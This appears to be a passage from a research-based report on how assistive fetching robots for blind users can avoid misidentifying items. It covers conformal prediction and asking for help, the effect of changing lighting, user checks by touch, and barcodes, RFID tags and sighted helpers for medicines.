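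Suppose someone has recorded the right answer for 99 past requests. Each request gets a score of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's confidence in the right item, and *q* is the 90th smallest score. For a new request, the robot forms a set of every item with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.7, the cut-off is 0.3. On a shelf where the model gives tomato soup 0.55, mushroom 0.35 and two other soups 0.05 each, the set contains tomato and mushroom, so the robot asks. If tomato gets 0.9, it is the only item in the set and the robot fetches it.

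The new request has a score as well, which the robot cannot compute because it lacks the right answer. But if the new request arises under the same conditions as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no higher than *q*, and whenever that is so, the right item is in the set. In general, with *N* recorded requests and an accepted error rate *ε*, *q* is the score at place (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, and

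P(right item is in the set) ≥ 1 − *ε*.

If the person always chooses correctly when asked, and stops the robot when the right item is not among the options, the robot acts wrongly in at most a fraction *ε* of cases, so *F* is at most *ε*.

The guarantee does not require an accurate model, but a poor one produces larger sets and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with the weaker GPT-3.5 in tests without the physical robot, the system still met its 85 per cent target but asked for help in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67.

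Strict error targets require a lot of data. A target of one error in a thousand requires at least 999 recorded requests. With fewer, the formula gives no finite threshold, so the set includes every item on the shelf and the robot always asks.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot arm in an office kitchen, with requests such as putting a bowl in the microwave when one bowl was plastic and the other metal. They set its threshold using 400 recorded examples. With KnowNo, the robot chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent when it never asked. With a simpler rule, which adds options until their confidences reach a fixed total, it also scored 87 per cent but asked in 81 per cent of cases. With KnowNo, the robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks because the arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

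KnowNo's main limitation for a fetching robot is that its guarantee assumes the objects have already been described correctly. If the recogniser labels the mushroom soup as tomato, KnowNo can assign high confidence to the wrong can. The method therefore has to apply to recognition itself. *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (Xu, Kamat and Menassa, 2025) does this for rooms, matching written descriptions to overhead images of 1,504 rooms. The best single match was right only about 12 per cent of the time. When the system could ask for help in 15 per cent of cases, success rose to 31 per cent, against 19 per cent for a language model that chose its own set of options. That is a clear gain, but a robot with such weak recognition would have to ask nearly every time to be reliable. A guarantee may also cover something other than an object's identity. The 90 per cent coverage that *Learnable Conformal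 Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) reports for object detection applies to the position of the box round an object, so it does not help distinguish tomato soup from mushroom.

A fetch also takes several decisions, so mistakes accumulate. If a robot made ten decisions, each with an independent 90 per cent chance that its set of options included the right one, all ten sets would include the right option only 35 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each task as a whole by its least confident step. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, extended the idea to robots that follow spoken-style directions through a building, on routes of any length. They also measured how success rises as the robot asks more often.

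| Ask rate | Successful routes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% |
| 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 68.7% | 98.8% |

The helper in this simulation was a program that had the full map and never made a mistake. A person would do worse, and a blind person would have a difficulty that neither study addresses. The user can answer "tomato or mushroom?" when the request was unclear, but may have no way of telling if the robot asks "is this the tomato one?" because the label is unclear. KnowNo's guarantee depends on correct answers, so a fetching robot should determine whether the request or the label is unclear. It can ask the user about the request, but for an unclear label it needs another view, a feature that the user can feel, or a helper who can see.

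### When the room changes

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only under conditions like those in which the examples were collected. If someone records 400 requests in a bright kitchen, the scores reflect that lighting. At dusk, confidence in the right item falls, more of the new scores exceed *q*, and the right item drops out of the set more often than the target allows. Blur, glare and new packaging can also make recognition unreliable and break the guarantee in the same way.

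Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, set thresholds on ordinary photographs and applied them unchanged to several other collections, including one with added noise, motion blur and changes in brightness and contrast. Coverage, the share of images for which the set of candidate labels included the right one, fell below the 90 per cent target on every collection. One of these consisted of new photographs that other researchers had gathered to resemble the originals as closely as possible. In a test on that collection with a 99 per cent target, coverage was 97 per cent, which means three times as many misses as intended. Coverage stayed closest to the target with larger models, so better recognition also makes abstention more dependable.

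In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024), one variant of conformal prediction largely kept its coverage on difficult images by putting many more labels in each set, so the method need not fail silently. A robot that used this variant would ask more questions in a dim room. That caution is appropriate, but a user who hears six soups read out every evening may stop listening.

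Researchers have also tried to restore the guarantee with methods that allow in advance for a certain amount of change. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares such methods. On artificially damaged photographs, the ordinary method missed its target under every kind of damage. The most robust adjusted method kept its guarantee at the two mildest of five damage levels, and all the adjusted methods got worse as the damage increased. Similarly, Feliren and colleagues found that in new buildings, only one of six combinations of navigation model and test collection still met the target for whole routes.

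Another approach is to adjust the threshold continually as results come in. In *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023), methods of this type stayed closest to a 90 per cent target as the damage to the images changed, whether suddenly or gradually. But these methods need to be given the right answer after each prediction. If a blind user accepts mushroom soup as tomato, the software gets no correction, so it may record the error as a success and become less cautious. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting its examples at home with its user, which would at least match the lighting and shelves there. For look-alike items, a sighted person would probably have to supply the right answers, at least at first.

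Even when conditions stay the same, the guarantee holds only on average over all requests. Kasa and Taylor tested a collection of plant photographs in which a few species are common and most are rare. Overall coverage was 90 per cent, as intended, but between 43 and 74 per cent of the species fell below that level, depending on the model and method. A household robot could likewise meet its target on average but fall far short of it for items that look alike.

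### A secure grip on the wrong can

GuideFetch, the simulated fetching system by Yin and colleagues, has stricter completion checks than RoboFind, but they verify the physical task rather than the object's identity. The robot must make contact with both sides of the object and raise it at least 30 millimetres. During a one-second hold, the object must stay clear of its support and tilt by no more than 17 degrees. The robot carries the object to the user only after these checks pass. GuideFetch succeeded in 72 of 90 cases when one robot did everything in sequence and in 71 of 90 when a second robot shared the work. All 37 failures happened while the robot was gripping or holding the object.

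A separate step rejects any plan that names the wrong object, but it only compares words in the plan with words in a register of objects and places. If someone had put mushroom soup where the register lists tomato, the robot could have passed every check and delivered the wrong soup. The simulation also fixes the object to the gripper after the hold, so the object cannot fall on the way.

A fetching robot needs one check before it grasps an item and another after it lifts the item. RoboFind's check comes before any grasp would begin, but a gripper can still close on the neighbouring can. An identity check after the lift would catch that mistake.

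Critics have a more basic worry that when a check uses the robot's own camera, an image that misled the search may also mislead the check. RoboFind's check uses a single image taken by the same camera at the stop. The earlier example had 20 wrong finds in 100 requests and a check that accepts one wrong object in twenty. If 5 of those 20 have a cause that also defeats the check, such as a label that faces the wall, the check accepts all 5. It also accepts about one of the other 15, so about six requests in 100 end in a false success instead of one.

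The evidence suggests that sharing a camera is a serious problem for some errors but not for all. RoboFind's navigation model and identity check share a camera, yet the check rejected 27 of 28 wrong candidates because it compared them with pictures that the navigation model never received. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit from a separate vision-language model that watches a robot through its head camera, one of three cameras the control software already used, and steps in when a task goes wrong. With the supervising model, success rose from about half of 63 attempts to about three-quarters. However, the tasks involved a stapler, an eraser and coloured cubes, so they provide little evidence about telling one can from another.

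A second program can correct a misreading of a good picture, but it cannot recover a word that the picture does not show. The robot then needs another view of the label, which is easier to get with an arm because the robot can hold the can up to a camera and turn it until the label is visible. If the word "tomato" or "mushroom" still isn't legible, the robot should tell the user that it has a can of soup but could not read which kind.

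## The case for leaving the final check to the user

A third group would let the user decide whether an item is acceptable, even when the robot is confident. For example, if the robot picks up a can of soup but can't read which kind it is, the person who asked for the soup would decide whether to accept it. The robot would supply facts that the user can test, in order to raise *c*, the share of false successes that the user catches.

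### Why users want to stay in charge

The argument is partly about accuracy and partly about the user's control over their home. In *What My Eyes Can't See, A Robot Can Show Me*, Bonani, Oliveira and colleagues (2018) discussed robots with 20 blind people in four groups. Participants wanted to feel in control of a robot at all times and to be able to turn it off, and they worried that it might misrecognise an object. But many of their examples had a robot finding and fetching things, and they wanted it to do the whole job for most household chores.

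Independence also means not having to involve another person. *ShelfHelp* (Agrawal, Nayak and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which some shoppers with impaired vision would not ask shop staff for help with medicine or personal hygiene products. A remote helper who checks items through a robot's camera might be just as unwelcome at home, and users who check items by touch don't need one.

The user also has information that no recogniser has, such as that they bought tomato soup on Monday or that a visitor rearranged the shelf yesterday. They also know how much a mistake would matter to them. For *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who use AI tools. One double-checks any AI output about medicine but does not care whether a can of soda is Coke or Pepsi. A robot with one fixed threshold would treat medicine and soda alike.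 People who hold this view would rather let the user choose each time, for example by saying "just bring me a drink" or "tell me what you have found before you pick it up".

Studies of robots that guide blind people through buildings suggest that users value choosing when to act for themselves. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), six blind people used a suitcase-shaped robot in a Tokyo museum over three weeks. One button made the robot ask people to move aside, another made it ask for help, and a third gave a spoken description of the surroundings. Participants increasingly let the robot speak for them in noisy or crowded places but continued to handle quieter ones themselves. Earlier studies had found that people preferred to take over. In *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots* (Lindahl, 2026), Chieko Asakawa, one of the researchers,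 said that many users want to be able to choose and that more automation is not always better.

Preferences may also change with experience. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), an earlier museum study of shared control, suggests that familiarity with a robot affects how people use it. The study included three people who had never used a robot and two who had already done five or six trials. In one mode, an experimenter simulated the robot's responses.

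These studies show what people prefer, but not whether they delegate at the right moments. A user finds out within seconds if a crowd ignores the robot's request to move, but may not find out until dinner that the robot brought mushroom soup instead of the soup they asked for.

### Guiding the hand to the object

ShelfHelp guides users to a product on a supermarket shelf, and they pick it up themselves. It is a cane with two cameras, connected to a laptop in a backpack. The user supplies one picture of the product. A detector marks everything on the shelf that looks like a product, and the software compares each item with the picture much as RoboFind does, with the same threshold of 0.6.

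The cane then gives spoken directions in one of two modes. In the continuous mode, it says "keep on going right" until the hand is level with the product, then "stop". In the discrete mode, it gives a distance, such as six inches to the left. People do not move exactly six inches when told to, so Agrawal and colleagues gave 1,250 commands to 25 blindfolded volunteers, measured how far their hands moved, and fitted a normal distribution to the movements for each of 36 commands. A planner uses these distributions to choose a sequence of commands. Its score rises when the hand reaches the product, drops with every command, and drops by more for switching between directions.

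Fifteen blindfolded, sighted students each retrieved five products in each mode, and the same five with a person guiding them over a video call. In 21 of 150 attempts, the software failed to locate the product in the first scan, usually because the product was outside the camera's view. The directions brought the hand to the right place every time, but participants picked up the neighbouring item in 14 attempts. They were holding the cane in one hand and grasping with the other, and the next product was often only an inch or two away. With the human caller, participants got the right product in all 75 attempts, though the caller corrected some who first picked up a wrong one.

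The cane made no such check after the grasp, which is when these errors occurred. Agrawal and colleagues warn that blindfolded students are not a reliable substitute for blind users, who may be better at telling neighbouring products apart by touch.

*Touvigation*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a phone app that also tells the user what the object should feel like. The team first interviewed eight blind and low-vision people, who complained that current tools often leave out material and texture, which they need to tell similar objects apart. The user wears the phone on the chest. The app stores the target's position on a three-dimensional map, so it can keep guiding the user when the object is out of view. It gives directions as clock positions and distances in steps, adjusted to the user's stride. Within about 75 centimetres of the object, it switches to hand movements measured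 in palm widths, describes the object's height, material and shape, and suggests large things to touch first, such as the edge of the table.

Twelve blind people looked for a thermos cup in two unfamiliar rooms, with other objects nearby. Each made four attempts with the app, four with Doubao, a commercial AI assistant that all of them already used, and four with only a rough hint such as "on a table". The mean times below count each failure as 240 seconds, the time limit.

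| | Right object | Wrong object | Out of time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touvigation | 48 | 0 | 0 | 78 s |
| Doubao | 28 | 8 | 12 | 170 s |
| No assistant | 41 | 4 | 3 | 106 s |

One participant knew from the tactile description that the cup was metal and could rule out objects of similar shape by touching them. Another knew that it was about eight inches tall, so he swept his hand at that height and passed over shorter things without knocking them down. However, the app also gave better directions than Doubao, so the experiment does not show how much the tactile descriptions contributed. It also did not require anyone to tell apart two cups of the same model. One participant asked how she would know that a thermos was the one she wanted, and thought she might have to call somebody to verify it.

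The user's check also depends on where the description comes from. If a system describes whatever its camera has picked out, the description will fit that object even if it is the wrong one. Checking by touch that the object matches the description, for example that it is a metal cylinder, could catch a grasp of a neighbouring product that feels different, but it would not catch a recognition error. To catch a recognition error, the user has to compare the object with something that did not come from the same image, such as their own memory or a profile made when they taught the robot the object.

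A second study by Bonani and colleagues suggests that spoken facts are not always enough. Twelve blind people tried to assemble a seven-piece puzzle with help from Baxter, a stationary robot with two arms. In one version the robot only spoke, describing each piece's shape, number of edges and size relative to the others, and saying where the piece should go. In the other it also led the person's hand to the piece, pointed to its place in the box and helped to correct the orientation after two failed attempts. All 12 finished with the physical help, but only 2 did so with speech alone. Placing a piece correctly took about 64 seconds with the physical help and 202 seconds without it.

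A researcher controlled the robot throughout, so it never had to recognise a piece itself. Some of the failures probably came from having to turn and fit the puzzle pieces, which people don't have to do with a can of soup. Still, the spoken version described shapes and sizes that people could feel, and ten of them could not finish. A fetching robot might do better if it also turned the can so that the user's fingers touched the feature it was describing.

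### How blind people check AI answers now

Many blind people already check the answers they get from AI tools. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024), a qualitative study, found that blind participants tried tools where mistakes mattered little, used their other senses and what they knew of the situation, compared apps and devices, and chose when to involve a sighted person.

People interviewed by Sakib and colleagues described several ways of checking an AI's answers. One person takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the answer "bottle" if she gets it three times. Another scans the barcode first and then checks whether the AI's description agrees. A third asks the AI whether it is sure, and it once changed its answer from "red" to "maroon". For money or documents, one participant gives up on an AI that is "acting weird" and calls a human volunteer.

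Some of these checks would work better than others with a fetching robot. Context helps the user catch absurd mistakes, such as a description that puts an accordion in a kitchen, but not plausible ones, such as an item in a cupboard misidentified as mushroom soup. The robot can take the extra pictures itself, but it could still make the same mistake on each one. Asking "are you sure?" is a weak test, since a language model may change a correct answer just because the user questioned it.

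Checking with a second app is more promising. Once the user is holding the can, they could photograph it with their own phone, which has a different camera from the robot's and probably uses a different recognition model. The two are therefore less likely to make the same mistake. But the user then has to find the label and get it into the picture, which is the difficulty the robot's camera was supposed to remove.

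### Letting the user hear the doubt

An interface can make these checks easier by telling the user which part of an answer is doubtful. The simplest way is to state a confidence, such as "there is a 20 per cent chance that I am wrong". Chen, Iyer and Pavel note two problems with this in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025). Many commercial MLLMs (vision-language models) do not provide the scores needed to calculate a confidence, and one number for a whole paragraph does not show which claim is weak.

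Researchers tried showing users several descriptions of the same image. Fifteen blind and low-vision people assessed descriptions of nine images, which the researchers chose because they were difficult or ambiguous. For some images, participants got a single description. For others, they got either a list of nine descriptions (three from each of three models) or both a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed and a combined description that included the variants. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable.

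Participants reported on average 0.53 unreliable claims per image with a single description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the summary. Their reliability rating for the descriptions fell from 5.78 out of 7 with a single description to 4.76 with the list and 3.93 with the summary. They also raised more false alarms with the summary, 13 in total compared with 5 for single descriptions. But they found far more real problems, so false alarms fell from 22 to 12.5 per cent of the factual claims they reported.

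Lower trust was appropriate here because the images were hard. The study does not show whether the same display would make people doubt a correct description of an easy image. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the three in the study, so users might read many summaries before finding an error.

The method can reveal an error only if the descriptions differ on it. If all nine share a mistake, the summary lists it as a point of agreement. One participant said that agreement among the descriptions made her feel "pretty secure".

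The wording of a description also affects people's judgement. One participant trusted a single description because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although the image was one of those whose descriptions had the most factual errors. When Chen and colleagues asked how the system should express support for a claim, five people preferred a count of the models that agreed, four preferred percentages and four wanted no indication. Only two preferred phrases such as "well-supported", which others found ambiguous. A robot should therefore probably let its user choose among these options.

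Differences between descriptions can also show the user what to test. One image showed a medicine container that one model described as square and another as rounded. A participant pointed out that he could settle this at once if he were holding it.

A robot can also describe the item before it picks it up, so that the user can refuse it or ask for more detail. *ObjectFinder*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes smart glasses that similarly announce an object's direction and distance and let the user decide what else to ask. Eight blind people who tried the glasses valued the information about the target's surroundings. But only 82.5 per cent of the spatial information in the scene descriptions was accurate, so a robot should not rely on a language model to determine where a can stood; it can record where its gripper closed instead.

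If the robot checks the item's identity after lifting it and the result contradicts that description, it should tell the user. Sakib and colleagues recommend that AI agents ask for explicit confirmation before any action that cannot be undone. With soup, that action is opening the can. The user does this, so they can still check the can by hand after the robot hands it over.

### A handover script for a can of soup

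Once the robot has lifted a can and stopped beside the user, it could say: "I have a full can of soup, about 11 centimetres tall, with a ring pull. It stood second from the left on the middle shelf. I read 'tomato' on the label, but glare hid part of it."

The robot should finish speaking before it holds out the can. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CANINE*, a study of training for robot guide dogs, that a blind person taking something from a robot arm has to position their hand and time their grasp without seeing the arm approach. Once the user has the can, they can compare it with what the robot said and feel for any mark they have put on it.

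| Fact | Can the hand test it? | Does it separate tomato from mushroom? |
|---|---|---|
| Full can, 11 cm tall | Yes, by size and weight | No, if both soups come in the same can |
| Ring pull | Yes | Only if the other can has none |
| Second from the left | Only by going to the shelf and feeling for the gap | Yes, if the user keeps the cans in order |
| "Tomato" on the label | No, though some low-vision users can read it | Yes |
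| User's own rubber band | Yes | Yes, if the user marks only tomato soup |

The facts that are easiest to test are the least useful for identifying the flavour. Suppose the partly hidden label leaves odds of 4 to 1 that the soup is tomato. The user then confirms the height, the weight and the ring pull. Mushroom soup in the same can would have passed all three tests, so the odds are still 4 to 1. But after three correct statements, the user may find the robot's claim about the flavour more believable.

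A rubber band is much better evidence. Suppose the user puts one on 90 per cent of tomato soup cans and, by mistake, on 1 per cent of mushroom soup cans. A band is 90 times as likely on a tomato can as on a mushroom can, so finding one raises the odds that the can is tomato from 4:1 to 360:1. If there is no band, the odds fall to about 2:5, and the user should ask the robot to look again. The robot doesn't need to mention the band, because the check is more useful if the user feels for it without a prompt.

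The script would improve if the robot also compared the can with the others on the shelf to find differences the user could feel. Telling the user "The mushroom soup has a flat lid" is more useful than giving the can's height. If the robot finds no such difference, it should say that the cans can't be told apart by touch and offer to take another picture or scan the barcode.

### Who does the work, and who takes the blame

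Critics object that this approach gives the user a job the robot was supposed to do. Spending 30 seconds checking each of ten fetches a day would take about 30 hours a year. Sakib and colleagues make a similar complaint about the participant who takes several pictures of everything, since the system could do that work itself. Alharbi and colleagues add that developers of these tools often overlook how much checking blind users do.

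Supporters can answer that the amount of work depends on the design. In the thermos study by Wang and colleagues, participants rated their workload at 24 out of 100 with Touvigation, 50 with Doubao and 44 with no assistant. They said Doubao was mentally demanding because they constantly had to check its answers against their own touch and movement. With Touvigation they also confirmed the object by touch, but the app told them what to feel for. A user can also skip the check when the item hardly matters.

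Users' tendency to blame themselves is a harder problem. Bonani and colleagues told their 12 participants that the study was evaluating the robots, not the participants' skill. Even so, when something went wrong, five mainly blamed themselves, five gave mixed explanations and only two blamed something else. A participant in Sakib and colleagues' study explained a failed recognition as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that her photograph must have been poor.

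A fetching robot takes its own pictures, so users have no reason to blame themselves for a poor one. But they may blame themselves for approving the wrong item in a final check. After an accident, the manufacturer could also argue that the user approved the item. Sakib and colleagues want interfaces to tell users whether a poor image or the model caused a failure. A robot could do this by saying "the label was in shadow", and it could keep the picture and a record of what it told the user.

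Users still cannot tell some pairs of items apart by touch or memory. A user who has to confirm one of these items can only guess, and becomes responsible for an answer they could not check.

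## The case for codes, tags and human helpers for critical items

If neither the robot's camera nor the user's fingers can tell two items apart, the user needs another way to identify them. A fourth group thinks a robot should never rely on appearance to identify anything that could hurt someone, such as medicines, foods with allergens and cleaning chemicals. Instead, it should read a code or a radio tag, or show the item to a sighted person. The extra effort is justified because mistakes can cause serious harm. In the American Foundation for the Blind's *Access to Drug Labels Survey Report*, people who had trouble reading drug labels described illness and hospital stays.

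### What a photograph of a medicine leaves out

The best evidence for this view comes from photographs that blind people took of medicine packages. Davis, Xie and Gurari (2019), in *Challenges for Blind and Vision Impaired Users*, examined the 265 VizWiz photographs mentioned earlier. Two people coded the images independently, with 85 to 95 per cent agreement. Of the photographs, 46 per cent were legible, 40 per cent clearly indicated what information the user wanted, and 40 per cent had little background clutter. Only 6 per cent, or about 16 photographs, contained complete information.

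Even a sharp photograph is often not enough, because a medicine's name, strength, instructions and expiry date may be on different sides of the box. A code avoids this problem because the robot can use one number to look up the whole record.

However, the study measured photographs, not the answers people received, and a robot can turn the box and take another picture. The result is strong evidence against identifying a medicine from a single picture, but weaker evidence against using a robot that takes several and does not guess.

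Some camera tools for medicines also work well. Habibullah, AlHammoud and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to improve the safe and effective use of medicines*, reviewed seven studies, including one of an app that recognises eye-drop bottles. The 68 participants had poor sight in at least one eye, and the app multiplied their odds of identifying a bottle correctly by twelve. *Clinical Validation of a Handheld Deep Learning Tool* tested software that matches the text on such bottles. For 11 products, the software found the right name in 54 to 94 per cent of images and returned "no match" for all the other images. Telling apart two strengths of the same drug would be a harder test, but a complete ban on using the camera seems too strict. It would be enough to require other evidence as well.

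### Barcodes

A barcode represents a number as bars and gaps, and software looks up that number in a product database. The 13-digit version used on groceries ends in a check digit, chosen so that

(*d*₁ + *d*₃ + … + *d*₁₃) + 3 × (*d*₂ + *d*₄ + … + *d*₁₂)

is a multiple of ten. If the scanner misreads one digit, the total is no longer a multiple of ten and the scanner rejects the reading. A blurred barcode therefore usually gives no answer, whereas a blurred label may give a wrong one. Tomato and mushroom soup also have different numbers, however similar their labels are. The user who told Sakib and colleagues that he or she scans a can before asking an AI about it relies on this exactness.

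The scanner still needs a clear view of the barcode, which is usually on only one side of the package. A robot can find the barcode on a can by turning the can in front of its camera. A box is harder because the gripper may cover the barcode, and the robot then has to put the box down and grasp it differently.

A barcode can retrieve a product's full ingredient list, including allergens that an AI description may leave out. *It's trained by non-disabled people* reports a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people in which the most common error in AI descriptions of products was missing critical information, such as the brand or the ingredients. However, the barcode database may be out of date if the manufacturer has changed the recipe.

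A barcode also identifies only the product that the manufacturer packed. If someone refills a coffee jar with gravy granules, the jar still scans as coffee. An ordinary product code does not include the prescribed dose or the patient's name. In PocketMed, one of the systems that Habibullah and colleagues review, a pharmacist enters the prescription and generates a QR code, which the patient scans to get the details. Thirty people tried it, but the reviewers judged that the study had not measured its outcomes reliably.

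### Finding a tagged object by radio

A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag is a chip with a flat antenna, often on a sticker. It draws power from the reader's radio signal, so it needs no battery, and it sends back its own number. Ultra-high-frequency tags work over several metres, in the dark and through cardboard or a wooden cupboard door. Deyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2010) report in *RFID-Guided Robots for Pervasive Automation* that one reader ran for more than 60 days without receiving a false number. They put the rate of false readings below one in a million.

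Deyle, Reynolds and Kemp (2014), in *Finding and Navigating to Household Objects with UHF RFID Tags*, tested how well a robot could find tagged objects in a house. The robot had an antenna on each shoulder. It first drove around the search area, swinging the antennas from side to side and recording how strong each tag's signal was and where it picked the signal up. When someone asked for an object, the robot returned to where that tag's signal had been strongest and turned to face the strongest signal.

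The robot then drove forward, steering towards the side with the stronger signal. Its turning speed was

*κ* × (*R*_left − *R*_right),

where *R* is the signal strength at each antenna and *κ* sets how sharply the robot turns. In open space, the power that returns from a tag is proportional to 1/*d*⁴, where *d* is the distance, so halving the distance makes the reply 16 times as strong. Furniture and walls reflect the signal and make it far less regular indoors, which is why the robot followed the signal instead of calculating the tag's position.

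The researchers put each of nine objects in each of nine places, for a total of 81 searches. The robot detected the tag in 69 of them. It missed the TV remote seven times, the keys four times and the hairbrush once. The metal in the remote and the keys probably blocked the signal. The robot detected the medicine box, the medicine bottle and the vitamin bottle in all 27 of their searches, even though one of the places was inside a kitchen cabinet.

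The robot stopped on average 36 centimetres farther from the tag than the closest it could have reached, and faced 23 degrees away from it. That is good enough to find the right shelf but not to grasp a bottle. Later systems from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) combine tags with a camera on the gripper. *Robotic Grasping of Fully-Occluded Objects using RF Perception* (Boroushaki, Leng and colleagues) uses this combination to retrieve objects that are completely hidden behind others. *RFusion* (Boroushaki, Perper and colleagues, 2021) puts the antenna on the gripper as well, and merges the radio and camera data to narrow down the object's position. RFID Journal's *MIT Researchers Commercializing RFID and Computer Vision Robotics* describes a robot that uses the tag to identify and locate the object, and the camera to build a model of the surroundings.

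### Checking the bottle in the gripper

A robot can also use radio tags to distinguish between bottles that look identical. Deyle, Anderson and colleagues (2008), in *A foveated passive UHF RFID system for mobile manipulation*, put three identical medicine bottles about two centimetres apart. The robot swept a short-range antenna past them in one-centimetre steps, raising the antenna's power at each step until the tags responded. The wanted bottle was at the position where its tag needed the least power.

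A tag can also confirm an object's identity after the robot grasps it. Deyle, Tralie and colleagues built four small antennas into a robot's fingers (*In-Hand Radio Frequency Identification (RFID) for Robotic Manipulation*, 2013). They placed ten tagged objects in the gripper, each in seven positions, and tried two types of tag. The table gives the number of successful readings for five of the objects.

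| Object in the gripper | Ordinary tag ($0.20) | Tag made for metal ($2.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine bottle | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Medicine box | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Water bottle | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Fork | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Metal drinks can | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The antennas also pick up other tags within about 50 centimetres, and the strongest reply does not always come from the object in the gripper. In one test, the robot was holding a mobile phone whose tag gave one of the weakest replies. When the robot lifted its arm away from the table, the antennas picked up only the phone's tag.

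Tags can also identify people. In ten trials by Deyle, Nguyen and colleagues, a robot took a TV remote or a medicine bottle to a person who wore a tagged wristband, then correctly identified whatever the person handed back. In a home where two people take medicines, tagged wristbands could help the robot bring each bottle to the right person.

### Talking labels and labels for the fingers

One advantage of a talking prescription label is that a pharmacist attaches it while filling the bottle, when the contents are known. ScripTalk, the best-known example, uses a chip in the label and a reader that speaks the medicine's name, dose and instructions. The robot's antennas may not work with the chip, because RFID systems use different frequencies. But the robot could bring the bottle to the user's reader, and the user would hear the pharmacist's information directly instead of relying on the robot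 to identify the medicine.

The evidence that talking labels improve health is weak. Habibullah and colleagues found one study of ScripTalk talking labels, a five-year review of the records of 100 veterans. ScripTalk alone did not significantly reduce hospital stays. Users who also had a pillbox averaged 1.46 stays, compared with 2.14 for those without one, but pillbox users may differ in other ways. Hospital stays are also an indirect measure of whether someone picks up the right bottle.

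Labels that people read by touch had better results in the same review. Among 100 braille readers in India, errors in taking medicines fell from 46.2 to 5 per cent with braille prescriptions, though the study did not control for other causes of the change. In another study, people identified eye-drop bottles with 92.3 per cent accuracy by feeling raised shapes on a plastic ring. These aids let the user catch the robot's mistakes without electronics, but many blind people do not read braille. All three discussion groups in *Co‐Designing Medication Safety Interventions for Community Pharmacy* also complained that dispensing stickers cover the braille on boxes, and pharmacists surveyed for *A cross-sectional evaluation of community pharmacists' opinions* suggested leaving it uncovered.

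### A sighted person on a video call

Half of the 86 people in the product survey used remote sighted help to identify products at least once a week. Be My Eyes connects callers with volunteers, and Aira connects them with trained interpreters. A robot could show the helper the view from its wrist camera and turn a medicine bottle when the helper asks. The helper could then find both the strength and the expiry date, which a single photograph may not show if they are on different sides. A helper can also correct a wrong pick, as the human guides did in the ShelfHelp trials.

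A helper must be available, and can still misread small print. Poor light makes labels harder for helpers to see too. For medicines, a pharmacist is a better choice than a volunteer. APH ConnectCenter's *Talking to Your Pharmacist* describes Accessible Pharmacy, an American mail-order service for blind and low-vision people that identifies medicines by video through the Be My Eyes app. Be My Eyes says the service delivers free of charge and offers more than ten types of accessible packaging, including ScripTalk.

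### Why a tag adds independent evidence

Glare can hide a zero and make 100 milligrams look like 10, but it does not alter the number stored in a radio tag. The tag can still be wrong for other reasons, such as someone sticking it on the wrong bottle.

Suppose the camera mistakes one pill bottle for another 2 per cent of the time, and 0.5 per cent of tags are on the wrong bottle. If these errors are independent and the robot requires both checks to agree, the probability that a wrong bottle passes is 0.02 × 0.005, or one in 10,000. The right bottle fails at least one check about 2.5 per cent of the time, in which case the robot can call a helper.

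The benefit of a tag depends on how the bottle was identified when it was tagged. If the user identified it with a camera app, the tag may repeat the app's mistake. In the worst case, the robot's camera also misreads every wrongly tagged bottle, and a wrong bottle passes both checks one time in 200. A pharmacist who tags the bottle while filling it avoids this problem.

The camera can also catch errors in the tags. If someone has swapped the tags on two bottles, a robot that relies on tags alone will bring the wrong bottle every time, but one that also reads the label will usually detect the conflict on the first fetch.

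### Cost, privacy and upkeep

The tags are cheap. At the prices in the gripper study, 40 ordinary tags cost $8 and 40 tags for metal cost $100, although the robot also needs a reader and antennas. Tagging every new packet is the larger burden. A pharmacy can tag medicines, but someone at home has to tag the bleach, ideally straight after scanning its barcode.

People can also attach tags badly. When Deyle, Nguyen and colleagues tested their robot with 37 tagged items on a shelf, it read an average of about 24 from each of 36 places in the room. It never read two of the tags, one on a metallic toothpaste tube and one that someone had wrapped over itself on a medicine bottle. The researchers left open how well tags survive long handling.

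Tags raise a privacy concern because a stranger with a reader could detect them from a few metres away. A tag that stores only a number reveals little without the household's database, so it is safer than one that stores the drug's details, which Deyle, Anderson and colleagues suggested as a future option. A human helper on video sees much more than either tag would reveal. More than half of the people in the product survey said they would use only AI when privacy mattered most. For them, a tag may be more acceptable than a human check.

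### Sorting one kitchen and one bathroom

The only items that need a code are those where a mix-up could injure someone and the user could not reliably notice it by touch or smell before using the item. In one home, the division might look like this:

| Item | Likely mix-up | How the robot should identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription tablets | Another bottle from the same pharmacy | Tag or talking label from the pharmacist |
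| Eye drops | Another small dropper bottle | Tag, with a raised ring for the user |
| Biscuits, for someone with a nut allergy | The version with nuts | Barcode, with a helper to read the current ingredients |
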